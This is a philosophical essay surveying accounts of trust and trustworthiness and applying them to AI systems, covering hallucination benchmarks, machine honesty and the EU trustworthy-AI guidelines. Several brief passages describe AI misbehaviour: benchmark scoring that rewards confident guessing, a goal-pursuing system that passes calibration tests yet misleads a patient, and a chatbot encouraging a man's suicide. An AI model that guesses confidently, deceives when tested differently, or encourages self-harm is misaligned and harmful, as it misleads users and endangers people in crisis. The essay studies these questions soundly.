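A person can meet Jones's definition without anyone knowing it, and trustworthiness that nobody can detect is of little use. Jones therefore distinguishes basic trustworthiness from "rich trustworthiness", which also requires people to signal reliably what others can count on them for. People signal this mainly through their actions, because a listener needs some reason to believe the words "trust me".

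Signalling well takes self-knowledge. A junior doctor who can recognise common skin conditions but not rare ones needs to know where her competence ends before she can tell a patient. She also has to understand what the patient will take as a signal, which can be hard when they come from very different cultures. Certification boards can help by vouching for people's skills, and friends can help by telling us when we overrate our own. But good signals can fail when the audience is prejudiced, as when the jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* dismissed Tom Robinson's testimony.

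Jones also uses rich trustworthiness to explain how to respond to unwelcome trust. The neighbour does not have to feed the cat just because the owner is counting on him, but he should tell her in good time that he won't. Someone who ignores such expectations will often let people down without meaning to, while someone who sees them everywhere will interfere in matters nobody has entrusted to them.

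Some philosophers, including Nancy Nyquist Potter, go further and treat trustworthiness as a virtue. Jones disagrees, using the example of a spy in the command of a genocidal army. The army counts on the spy to help its campaign, and the resistance counts on the spy to stop it, so being trustworthy to the resistance requires being untrustworthy to the army. Honesty does not conflict with itself in this way, because it can never require a spy to lie, though justice may. The argument counts against trustworthiness as a general trait that a person displays to everyone, but it leaves room for Potter's narrower notion of "specific trustworthiness", which a person has within a particular relationship.

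### Trust the trustee does not know about

People sometimes fall asleep on trains, trusting the strangers around them not to take advantage. Suppose a man is absorbed in a book and has not noticed that the woman opposite him is asleep. Baier allows that we can trust people who do not know that we trust them. This case is harder for McGeer and Pettit, who think, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a trustor must make her reliance clear so that the trustee can treat it as a reason. The encyclopedia concludes that if unnoticed trust is as common as Baier thinks, responsiveness theories are incomplete.

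The objection is weaker against Jones, who says only how a trustworthy person *would* respond. The man on the train is trustworthy to the sleeping passenger if he would take her dependence seriously on noticing it. Jones says the same of Kant, who was probably an obliging man and would have kept to his usual hours for his neighbours' sake if he had known that they set their clocks by him. That would make him trustworthy in this matter, even though his walks were only a habit. If he had found out, the same walks could have come to express his trustworthiness.

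The trickster is a harder case for Jones. Madoff's investor is competent and treats his need for money as a compelling reason, so she is trustworthy to him on Jones's definition. This seems right, since these traits are what make her easy to exploit. But Jones also says that trusting someone is expecting them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them, and Madoff expects this of the investor. To avoid saying that he trusts her, Jones needs "expecting" to mean more than predicting.

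### Holding people responsible

Holton distinguishes trust from mere reliance by how the trustor regards the trustee. He draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished treating someone as a person responsible for their actions from treating them as an object to be managed. We feel gratitude and resentment towards people when we take the first attitude, which Holton calls the participant stance. For Holton, trusting someone means relying on them while taking this stance, and includes being ready to feel betrayed if they let us down. The trustee needs no particular feeling or motive, but it must make sense to hold them responsible.

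Holton answers the trickster problem by arguing that the trickster uses his victim as an instrument and so does not trust her. Cogley doubts that the participant stance can distinguish trust from this kind of reliance. He focuses on a version by Pamela Hieronymi, in which the trustor pays special attention to the other person's reasons. But Madoff pays close attention to his victim's reasons without trusting her. Motorists at a junction also rely on each other's reasons for obeying the law, yet a driver who gets cut off may be angry but has no cause to feel betrayed. Holton's own version fares better here because it includes a readiness to feel betrayed, which Madoff lacks. However, it does not explain when someone would be right to feel betrayed, which they might not be if, for instance, the trustee failed by accident.

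In Hawley's counterexample, a woman cooks dinner every night, and her partner comes to rely on it. He treats her as a person and may well be grateful. But he knows that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust. If she does not cook one evening, he has no right to feel betrayed. Reliance from the participant stance is therefore not enough for trust.

Walker's account adds that the trustor expects the trustee to act as they *should*, but it leaves the trustee's motives almost entirely open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the motives she allows include goodwill, pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation and even "fear of penalties for poor performance". A doctor who is careful only because she is afraid of losing her licence could be trustworthy for Walker, but not for Baier or Jones. The patient would get the same examination whatever the doctor's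 motive, but a patient who learned that it was fear might wonder how careful the doctor was when nobody could check.

The dinner case is a problem for Walker too, because the partner might wrongly come to think that the cook *ought* to make his dinner. Hawley argues that a theory of trust has to explain what makes such expectations appropriate.

### Commitment

Hawley herself explains this by saying that the cook has no commitment to making dinner. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. D'Cruz repeats Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. You might plan on eating the leftovers, but the colleague owes you no apology if she finishes everything herself.

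Hawley writes that to be trustworthy in some respect, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". She understands commitments very broadly, as explicit or implicit, trivial or weighty, welcome or unwelcome. Some come with a role, so a doctor has commitments to patients she has never met.

The commitment need not be to the trustor, and the trustee need not know that anyone is relying on it. If your daughter's friend has promised to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do so, even though she has promised you nothing.

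Hawley later added that trustworthiness requires good judgement. According to Kelsall's summary of Hawley's 2019 book, trustworthy people keep their commitments and avoid making ones they cannot keep. Someone who sincerely promises to help everybody may be untrustworthy simply because they lack the time. Jones likewise asks people to know the limits of their competence and make them clear.

Hawley can also account for the trickster. Suppose a fraudster asks you for 1,000 dollars to release an inheritance that does not exist, and you agree to pay. Because he deceived you, you are not committed to paying, though you may think you are. The fraudster knows this, so he does not trust you. D'Cruz thinks this is a good reply.

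Hawley's broad notion of commitment makes some cases difficult to judge. On her view, we can acquire commitments through other people's expectations unless we warn them not to rely on us. The cook has not let her partner down, because he knows how she feels. But if she had made dinner every night for ten years without ever discussing it, the two of them could reasonably disagree about whether she had let him down. Many domestic arguments are like this, so the theory describes them fairly, but we cannot always use it to settle who is right.

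### The navy veteran and the financier

Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, objects that trust and commitment do not always go together. He takes his main case from Judith Herman's book *Trauma and Recovery*. A sailor's ship had sunk, and a destroyer reached the survivors after they had been in the water for about twelve hours. Its crew followed naval procedure and rescued the officers first, although they were already fairly safe in lifeboats. The sailor and eight or nine others had to cling to a raft for another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. In therapy he became most upset when describing how his own side had let him down, and Herman writes that the rescuers' disregard for his life was more traumatic to him than the enemy attack or the fear of death.

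 Herman writes that the rescuers' disregard for his life was more traumatic to him than the enemy attack or the fear of death.

The rescuers kept their commitment, and the sailor knew the procedure, yet he felt betrayed. One could reply on Hawley's behalf that the navy also had an implicit commitment to rescue him. Kirton thinks this is ad hoc, because the explicit procedure cancelled any implicit commitment that conflicted with it. But the reply is stronger than he allows, because a rule about whom to rescue first need not cancel a commitment to rescue everyone, and a six-hour wait in cold water risked breaking that commitment.

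Kirton also discusses couples who agree that they owe each other no fidelity, but in which one partner still feels betrayed when the other sees someone else. A hidden commitment is much harder to find in these cases. He concludes that trust makes us vulnerable because we need to matter to other people, whatever they have agreed to do. This may well explain the feeling of betrayal. But he accepts that the trustees in his cases are not to blame for a betrayal, so the cases do little to show that the trustees were untrustworthy. The cases count more against Hawley's account of trust than against her account of trustworthiness.

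D'Cruz's counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust is a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default on their loans. He believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying but does not rely on them to do it, so by Hawley's definition he distrusts them. That seems the wrong word for someone who hopes they will default. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to other people as a threat. Hawley's definition probably needs a condition of this kind. Her account of trustworthiness can stay as it is, because borrowers who break their commitments are untrustworthy whether or not somebody profits from it.

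### Trusting someone as a friend

The phrase "regardless of motive" is harder for Hawley to defend. In Kelsall's example, John tells Charlie a secret, and Charlie promises to keep it. Charlie secretly dislikes John and keeps the promise only because John is rich and well connected. He has done what he committed to doing, so he is trustworthy on Hawley's account, but John would disagree if he found out Charlie's motive. Charlie is much like the sexist employer in McLeod's objection to Hardin, since both treat people well for reasons they could not admit to them.

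Kelsall defends Hawley by distinguishing trusting someone *to* do a thing from trusting them *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger. Suppose John trusts Charlie, as a friend, to keep a secret. The task determines what skills Charlie needs, in this case discretion, and the relationship determines what motive he needs, if any. Friends should act out of goodwill, and Charlie doesn't, so he is not trustworthy as a friend.

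Other relationships call for other motives. Kelsall imagines a Christian who has vowed to help a beggar and does so out of religious duty, without warmth. The beggar knows this and can still trust her, because he trusts her as a Christian and not as a friend. This explains why Baier's account seems right about friends and wrong about many other people. A patient who trusts someone as a doctor can expect her to be conscientious without expecting her to be fond of her patients.

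Kelsall argues that the relationship, not the nature of trust, makes certain motives necessary, just as the task makes discretion necessary. This is a reasonable defence against the objection that he has brought motives back into an account meant to do without them, but it leaves a lot to be settled about what each relationship requires. The sexist employer's staff do not expect affection from him. Whether he is untrustworthy as an employer depends on whether employers should value their staff for their work, and people can disagree about what a role demands.

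In Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, Renfield serves the count out of fear and a desire for immortality, while Van Helsing helps his friends out of goodwill. Kelsall also accepts the awkward result that if Renfield's obedience could never fail and Van Helsing's loyalty just might, Renfield would in one sense be the more trustworthy of the two. Kelsall thinks this is less strange than it sounds, because servants can betray evil masters even when that is the right thing to do.

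*Demoralising Trust* instead requires that the commitment actually motivate the trustee. Charlie fails this test because his promise has no influence on him. The commitment need not be moral, and can be to a person, a project or a goal. This standard is stricter than Hawley's and would exclude a doctor who kept her commitments only for fear of losing her licence. It also fits cases where nobody has done wrong. If a partner's commitment to a relationship fades, the other person's disappointment can hurt as much as betrayal without giving them grounds for a moral complaint.

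All these accounts require the trustee to be competent. The table sets out what else each of them demands.

| Account | What the trustee needs besides competence | Which motives are acceptable | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | Goodwill towards the trustor | Goodwill | The confidence trickster |
| Goodwill (Jones, 1996) | Goodwill, and being moved by the thought that someone is counting on them | Goodwill, broadly understood | The confidence trickster |
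| Owed goodwill (Cogley) | Goodwill that they owe the trustor because of their relationship | Goodwill | The dry-cleaner |
| Responsiveness (Jones's later view; McGeer and Pettit) | Treating the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason | Any that supports this response, which for Jones excludes fear and self-interest | Trust the trustee does not know about |
| Participant stance (Holton) | Responsibility for their actions | No particular motive | The cooked dinner |
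| Normative expectations (Walker) | Acting as they should | Many, including fear of penalties | The cooked dinner |
| Commitment (Hawley) | A commitment, and conduct that matches it | Any | The false friend |
| Commitment within a relationship (Kelsall) | A commitment, matching conduct, and any motive the relationship requires | Depends on the relationship | Dracula's servant |

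## O'Neill's account: competence, honesty and reliability

A patient who meets a doctor for the first time can rarely tell whether the doctor acts from goodwill, conscience or a sense of commitment, but she must still decide whether to take the doctor's advice. Onora O'Neill (2002) starts from decisions of this kind in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the Reith Lectures she gave on BBC radio. She mainly asks what evidence people need to trust the right people in the right matters.

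### Well-placed trust

O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and to refuse to trust the untrustworthy. Public figures often say that trust has declined and that we need more of it, but in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls this "a stupid aim". The investors who gave Bernie Madoff their savings already had too much trust. Mistaken distrust is harmful too. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she mentions parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles.

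Opinion polls measure only how much people say they trust. In 2007 the polling company Ipsos MORI found that 90 per cent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18 per cent trusted journalists. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill argues that such figures are useful to advertisers and political parties, who want to influence attitudes, but are little help to someone deciding whom to trust. If a pollster asked O'Neill whether she trusted schoolteachers, she would want to know what for. She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

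People's actions can also contradict what they tell pollsters. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill observes that people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want operations and get cross about delays. Anyone who seriously distrusted tap water could boil it. She accepts that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative.

### Where guarantees run out

O'Neill holds that we do not need trust where we have guarantees or proofs. If an AI system reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply them and need not trust the system. If the system assesses a mole, a biopsy would come close to proving what the mole is, but a clinic may use the system partly to spare patients unnecessary biopsies, so the patient has to decide without that proof.

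Most guarantees also depend on somebody keeping their word. A company's auditors must themselves be either trusted or checked, and so must the inspectors who might check on the night doctor. O'Neill concludes that "at some point we just have to trust". This shows that some trust must remain, but not how much. A second auditor, for example, makes fraud harder even if nobody checks that auditor.

### The three tests

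In the 2013 talk, O'Neill says that we judge whether someone is trustworthy in a particular matter by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable. They need to be all three. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not trust them to post a letter because they are forgetful. Others overestimate what they can do. A doctor who reads skin photographs expertly and reports on them truthfully is still unreliable if she often leaves them unopened for weeks.

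In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill adds motivation to competence, honesty and reliability, but she leaves it out of the later versions. This matters for cases like McLeod's sexist employer, who may be good at his job, truthful about pay and punctual in paying it. Counting motivation would give his staff a clear reason not to trust him. Without it, O'Neill must either argue that what he conceals makes him dishonest or say that his staff can trust him about pay and little else.

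The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites O'Neill for the view that we can trust people without presuming their goodwill, as we arguably do with strangers. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill (2002) contrasts the traditional doctor, whom a patient might know for years, with the teams of strangers who now treat people in hospital. She writes that we most readily trust those who take our interests into account, fulfil their roles and keep their side of bargains. An anaesthetist can do all this without feeling any warmth towards the patient. Friendship may require goodwill, as Kelsall argues, but a patient can trust an anaesthetist who is not her friend.

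Trustworthy people also need to give others usable evidence that they are trustworthy. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by offering to take them back without asking questions. Hardin attributed the refunds at Wanamaker's to the store's interest in its reputation. The two explanations are compatible, because a refund promise would be expensive for a shop that sold bad socks, so offering one is evidence that the socks are good.

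### What went wrong with audit

In the two decades before the Reith Lectures, British governments tried to make public services more trustworthy by inspecting and measuring them. O'Neill uses Michael Power's term for this, the "audit explosion", and argues that it often damaged the work it was supposed to improve.

According to O'Neill, officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and even the people who design them know that they are substitutes for the real aims. Much of what a good teacher does is hard to count, so officials count exam passes, and for the police they count the share of crimes cleared up. A league table that ranks schools by exam passes must also treat passes in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt.

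Officials then attach money and reputation to the indicators, which creates perverse incentives. A school gains by choosing an easier exam, even if the syllabus is worse. Suppose a surgical team can do either twelve short operations or three long ones in a day. A hospital that needs a shorter waiting list will do the twelve, even if the patients waiting for the long operations are in greater need. The public then criticises schools and hospitals for responding to incentives that the government gave them.

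League tables and complaints procedures are meant to make services accountable to the public. In practice, O'Neill says, schools and hospitals have to satisfy regulators, government departments and funders, whose demands can conflict. Hospitals, for example, had to put emergencies first but faced criticism for postponing routine operations, and they had too little spare capacity to handle both.

Record-keeping also takes time away from the work. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Some of it does not inform the people it is for. In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill describes consent forms so complicated that patients sign without understanding them. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a simpler, honest explanation might have earned more trust.

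O'Neill thinks deception damages trust but secrecy often does not, so she does not propose publishing more information as a remedy. Openness can even encourage deception. For example, head teachers may write bland, evasive references if they know the references may become public.

O'Neill has only weak evidence that audit reduced trust. She notes that reports of mistrust grew during the same years, and in 2009 she said that in any other field we would suspect that we had chosen the wrong remedy. But falling trust could have prompted the audits, or the audits could have exposed failings that deserved mistrust. She also relies on the kind of poll she considers a poor guide to trust, and by 2013 she was saying that polls show little evidence of a decline. In the Reith Lectures she partly avoids this problem by judging audit by its supporters' own standards. Her argument about perverse incentives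 does not depend on polls and is much stronger.

### Intelligent accountability and monitoring

O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability" instead. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves, and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. For instance, experienced midwives might examine how a maternity ward handled difficult births rather than count completed forms. The public would receive information they could trace to a particular source and check.

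O'Neill leaves the details open because they would differ from field to field. Alan Thomas, in a review of *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, finds her assumptions optimistic, including that the public will respond to good arguments and that public administration can advance the public good. Expert judges can also be too lenient with colleagues, which is one reason governments turned to numerical measures.

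This points to a broader objection, that O'Neill underrates monitoring. She mentions Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who was convicted in 2000 of murdering fifteen patients. Colleagues who interviewed him might have found him competent and plausible. A count of deaths among each doctor's patients is the kind of crude indicator that O'Neill distrusts, but it might have raised suspicion. She says herself that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, and a doctor's charm can influence a panel's judgement more easily than a count of deaths.

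Monitoring may also make people more trustworthy without making others trust them more. According to Thomas, O'Neill thinks the drive for openness has had this effect on people in public life. If trustworthiness matters more than trust, as she insists, that is at least a partial success. Some loss of trust may even be unavoidable since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, beyond some point the more we monitor people, the less we trust them.

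In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill concedes part of the objection. She accepts that some forms of accountability probably increase trustworthiness, notes that few people want to abolish financial audit, and calls for research into which forms work. Her criticism is a persuasive argument against using bad indicators, but it gives no general reason to monitor less.

### Applying the tests to AI

Competence and reliability apply easily to the diagnostic AI that classified the patient's mole. It is competent if it classifies moles correctly, and she would want to know its record on skin like hers. It is reliable if it does so consistently, for example by giving the same answer for a slightly darker photograph of the same mole. Honesty does not obviously apply to a system that can only answer "harmless" or "suspicious". A language model can also state how sure it is, so honesty at least seems relevant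 to it.

An honest adviser should admit what they do not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, measures something close to this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The firm looks at the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer, which it calls the "hallucination rate".

Two models can be equally competent but differ in candour, and an accuracy score can hide the difference. Suppose each answers 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first model guesses wrongly 60 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, and otherwise they decline to answer. Both score 60 per cent for accuracy, but the first gives 240 wrong answers and the second gives 20, which is about 29 per cent of the first model's answers and 3 per cent of the second's. If the first model knew more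 and got 800 right, but guessed at the same rate on the rest, it would still give 120 wrong answers.

Guessing is not necessarily dishonest, however. O'Neill distinguishes deceivers from people who make honest mistakes, including those who sincerely take on tasks beyond their competence. If nothing in a model's processing indicates that an answer is doubtful, a wrong guess is a failure of competence, because the model is bad at estimating what it knows. If the model represents the answer as doubtful but states it confidently anyway, the guess looks more like dishonesty. The hallucination rate counts both cases the same way.

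### Benchmarks and league tables

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. Benchmarks can share the faults O'Neill found in league tables. Questions with clear answers are easiest to mark, so a benchmark may miss other things a patient wants from an adviser, such as noticing what she is too embarrassed to ask. An overall score also combines very different abilities, as a school league table combines passes in physics and art.

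Benchmarks can also create perverse incentives if developers train models to score well on them. Suppose a benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a chance *p* of being right then gains *p* points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing pays however small *p* is. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the average gain from guessing is

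*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of 3 points, its chance of being right must be above three quarters. A benchmark without a penalty rewards guessing, just as a league table of exam passes rewards schools for choosing easier exams. The hallucination rate alone has the opposite weakness, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero, so readers need to see it alongside accuracy.

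In some ways benchmarks are better than league tables. O'Neill (2019) accepts in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* that consumer rankings can help people place trust if the products are standardised and the respondents are a representative sample. AI models are more standardised than schools, because testers can put the same questions to the same version that customers use. Making the questions representative is harder, since a model that is candid about obscure facts may not be candid about skin moles. A benchmark can be good evidence about the matter it tests, but people repeat the fault of league tables when they treat its score as a measure of trustworthiness in general.

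### Whether a machine can be honest

For O'Neill, deceivers mislead people intentionally. A thermometer that reads two degrees too low is inaccurate but not dishonest, and repairing it does not make it honest. If AI systems have no intentions, they too can only be accurate or inaccurate.

Owain Evans and colleagues, in *Truthful AI* (2021), define honesty without mentioning intentions. They define an honest AI as one that states only what it believes, and a truthful AI as one that states only what is true. They argue that developers should aim for truthfulness. A system that only had to be honest would have an incentive to adopt whatever beliefs were useful to state, which they call strategic delusion. It could also state negligent falsehoods, which are claims it should have been able to recognise as probably false.

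In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reply that these problems come from defining honesty too narrowly. They define an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together, and dishonest insofar as it gives them objective reasons for distrust. Objective reasons are those that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would consider when advising the person. A true and careful report can therefore be honest even if the listener finds it so unlikely that they take it for a lie.

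Their definition covers speaking, keeping promises and playing games fairly. It also explains how someone can be dishonest while saying only what they believe. In a story they take from the philosopher Bernard Williams, persecutors rowing along a river meet St Athanasius without recognising him and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows past. His answer is true but dishonest, because it leaves out what the persecutors need to know, though the danger to his life may well excuse him.

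Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle to explain what honesty requires in conversation. Under this principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. If the purpose is to share information, they should say enough but not too much, have evidence for what they say, stay relevant and be clear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that speakers should consider what is at stake for the listener. Suppose Norma has read a weather report and reasonably believes it will not rain. She can say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but she should qualify the claim for someone planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. By the same reasoning, an honest language model should be more cautious about a patient's mole than about a quiz question, even if its evidence is equally good.

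Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count negligent falsehoods as dishonest because they give listeners reason for distrust. By this standard, a model's confident guesses would often be dishonest, even without any intent to mislead. But they also describe dishonesty in speech as an *intentional* failure to cooperate, which would exclude many careless guesses. They leave intention out of their main definition, and their reply to Evans and colleagues works only if carelessness can make a statement dishonest.

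They then argue that honesty does not apply to mere tools. In their view, an honest act gives reasons for trust, not only for reliance. Following Holton, they hold that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. So something can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. They take no position on whether any AI system meets this condition.

This view conflicts with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose honesty as the key to making powerful AI safe. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable various claims are, and the case for its safety depends on preventing it from becoming an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that only agents can be persons, so such a system could be neither honest nor dishonest. They would call it reliable, like a calculator. This is a fair criticism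 of the word "honesty", but it does not show that the system would be unsafe, since accurate probabilities are just as useful whether we call the system honest or reliable. Anthropic avoids the inconsistency of calling a non-agent honest by describing its model Claude in much more personal terms, but it has to justify using them.

N. G. Laskowski's *Honest AI* (2025) makes a larger claim for honesty. Laskowski argues that honest agents meet the expectations that social norms entitle others to have, so an honest AI would be aligned, meaning it would act on the right human values. One case is a Belgian man who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged his belief that his death would help the climate. Laskowski considers the chatbot dishonest even if what it said about carbon emissions was true, because human norms forbid telling dangerous truths to people in crisis.

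Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think what honesty requires depends on the speaker's role. A professor leading a seminar on environmental ethics could honestly discuss a claim that a therapist should refuse to discuss with a patient. People use chatbots as friends, doctors, therapists and research assistants, often without saying which, so it is unclear what honesty requires of the chatbot. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also deny that honesty is enough for alignment, since it can be right to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

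They rely on Holton's view of trust to restrict honesty to persons. Elsewhere they adopt Hawley's definition, which requires commitments but does not mention personhood. Anyone who thinks a machine can have commitments could therefore accept their account of honesty without restricting it to persons.

If the restriction is correct, O'Neill's test of honesty cannot help a patient decide whether an AI is the kind of thing she can trust, because she would have to answer that question before applying the test. She can still ask whether the system's stated confidence matches its record, which statisticians call calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Testers can measure calibration without deciding whether a system has intentions. But a system capable of pursuing goals might be well calibrated on test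 questions and still mislead the patient when doing so served those goals. People value honesty in an adviser largely because it rules this out.

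## The argument that machines cannot be trustworthy

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think only something we can properly treat as a person can be honest. Several philosophers make a similar claim about trustworthiness and conclude that the phrase "trustworthy AI" rests on a mistake.

1. To be trustworthy, something must be reliable and must also have an extra factor.
2. The extra factor is a motive, an emotion or moral responsibility.
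3. AI systems have no motives or emotions and bear no moral responsibility.
4. Therefore, AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The second premise lists alternatives because philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. Critics of "trustworthy AI" try to avoid that dispute by arguing that AI does not meet the conditions of any of the main accounts of trust. This works only if they cover every plausible account.

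### The European guidelines

Critics usually target the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A group of 52 experts, which the Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. Smuha, who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that many lists of AI principles already existed, and that the group's harder task was to turn such principles into practical steps for developers. The group received over 500 comments on its first draft. Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary.

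According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements, which for a clinic's diagnostic AI would mean roughly the following:

- **Human agency and oversight:** a doctor can overrule the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** its results are accurate and repeatable, and the clinic has a plan for when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the clinic protects patients' photographs.
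- **Transparency:** patients know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** it works on all skin colours.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** its wider effects are acceptable, including those on future generations.
- **Accountability:** outsiders can audit it, and patients it harms can obtain redress.

None of these requires the system to have goodwill or to take the blame for anything. A clinic could meet all seven with a system that had no inner life, so the guidelines and their critics largely use "trustworthy" to mean different things. Smuha reports that the expert group's members were also divided over whether and how to discuss "artificial moral agents".

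The guidelines have since influenced binding law. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act repeats the seven principles, while noting that they are not binding in themselves. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, raises a different objection, that "trustworthy" is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good. She reviewed roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies. These guidelines linked trustworthiness to transparency, safety, privacy, human rights, economic growth and women's economic empowerment, but no principle appeared in all of them.

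She adds that the guidelines rarely discuss conflicts between these goods. For example, a developer who published every training photograph would make a diagnostic system more transparent but compromise patients' privacy. Most guidelines also overlook that transparency may reduce the need for trust by reducing uncertainty. They tend to assume that developers can produce trust on their own, although patients can always withhold it.

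The European guidelines partly escape this criticism, since they list trade-offs under accountability. Reinhardt's complaint also does not support the numbered argument, because a word can cover too much and still apply to machines. It does count against reducing trustworthiness to one score. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives the example of a weapons system that carries out strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. A single scale could rank it below a more reliable system without those safeguards.

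### Ryan's three accounts of trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Ryan breaks trust between people into five components and sorts theories of trust into three kinds by which components they include. The last column of the table gives his verdict on AI.

| Component of trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it? |
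|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will do something | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the trustee does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motive | Does not matter | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting, after weighing the evidence, that they will do what you are counting on them to do. AI can be trusted in this sense. For example, passengers in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get them home, believe it drives well, and be badly hurt if they are wrong.

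Ryan argues that the rational account of trust describes only reliance, since machines can disappoint us but not betray us. He also uses Potter's version of the sexist employer, who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict that he will behave, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which Ryan finds absurd. Finally, he follows O'Neill in arguing that trust can go beyond the evidence of past behaviour, as when people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before.

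The treaty example is weak, because a government may sign a treaty with an old enemy only because war would be worse, and that is reliance for practical reasons. The employer example is better, because it shows that we want more from people we trust than predictably good behaviour. But someone who thinks "trust" has both a thin sense and a richer one can accept this and still say that AI meets the thin one.

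Ryan's rational account also leaves out Hardin's requirement that trustees take our interests into account because they are ours, so something can meet Ryan's criteria without meeting Hardin's.

The affective account is the goodwill view of Baier and the early Jones. Ryan accepts that programmers might give AI something like motivational states, but he denies that it can consciously feel satisfaction or suffering. He argues that nothing can matter to a system that has no feelings, though it might act exactly as a caring person would.

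The normative account requires trustees to do what they ought to do. Ryan adds that they must understand what others expect of them, be free to refuse, and be fit to blame if they fail. Matthias argues that it would be unfair to blame the makers of machines that learn, because nobody fully controls what such machines do. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash by saying the car had made its own decision.

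The need to hold someone to account is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it does not prove that the car isn't responsible too. A hospital can be liable for a negligent doctor without the doctor becoming blameless. Few people would blame a car, but the reason must come from what cars are like, not from this need.

Ryan also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani in which Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but their car's robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but says it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani was merely disappointed. But on Baier's original wording, being let down is more than disappointment. Ryan would need to show that Tavani's feeling was misplaced, and his best argument is probably that the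 robot had no choice.

Ryan wants people to speak of "reliable AI" and to ask whether the organisations that build and use it are trustworthy. He does not recommend *distrusting* AI.

### Hatherley on medical AI

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) begins with two examples of one person relying on another, only the second of which involves trust. In the first, a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month plans a burglary on the assumption that she will do so again. In the second, a man in chronic pain goes to the family doctor who has treated him for fifteen years.

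Hatherley first explains the difference by motive. Hardin, Baier and the early Jones all require a trustee to have the right motives, and AI systems, he writes, "lack motivation entirely". He quotes Hardin: "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve Hardin's interests. This confirms that Hardin did not mean his account to cover machines that merely behave as if they had a stake.

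Hatherley also argues that trusting a doctor places an obligation on the doctor, at least if the doctor knows they are being trusted and the task is within their competence. An AI system, he says, cannot have obligations. If it missed a disease and the patient died, we would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He concludes that trusting an AI system is like trusting the sun to rise.

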